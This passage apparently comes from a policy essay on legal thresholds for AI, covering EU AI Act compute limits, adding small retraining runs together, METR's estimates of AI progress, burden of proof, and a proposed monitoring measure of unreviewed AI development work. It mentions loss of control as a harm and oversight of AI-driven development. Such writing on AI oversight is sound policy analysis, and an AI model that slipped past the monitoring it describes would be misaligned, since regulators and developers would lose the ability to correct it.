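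AI law already uses numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Neither threshold marks a sudden change in the model, but a developer can calculate whether it has crossed them. If a company retrained a model every week, using 1% of the original computing each time, no single run would come near a third, but 34 runs together would exceed it. A regulator could make a rule about whether to add the runs together.

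An arbitrary line can still work, but only if people can measure the quantity and it tracks the danger reasonably well. For drunk driving, a breath test takes minutes, and drivers can't change what counts as alcohol. Computing is also measurable, but it can be a poor guide to the danger because a short note can matter more than a long training run. The rate of AI progress tracks the danger more closely but is harder to measure precisely. METR's October estimate for Anthropic had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which spans the threshold of 2.

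With so much uncertainty, the burden of proof matters more than the exact number. On METR's account, a rule that applied once a doubling was plausible would have covered Anthropic by July, but a rule that required proof would not have. By using expectations and "cannot rule out", the companies have moved toward the more cautious kind of rule. Caution is harder to justify when the penalty is prison, because American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what is forbidden. Courts can clarify a vague rule as disputes arise, but usually after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is a loss of control.

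A legislator could instead set low, easily measured limits that lead only to closer inspection, and keep bans for clear cases. Anthropic's policy says that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with milder consequences may be sensible. One possible measure is the share of AI development work that no person reviews, which the Monitoring Act would have developers estimate.
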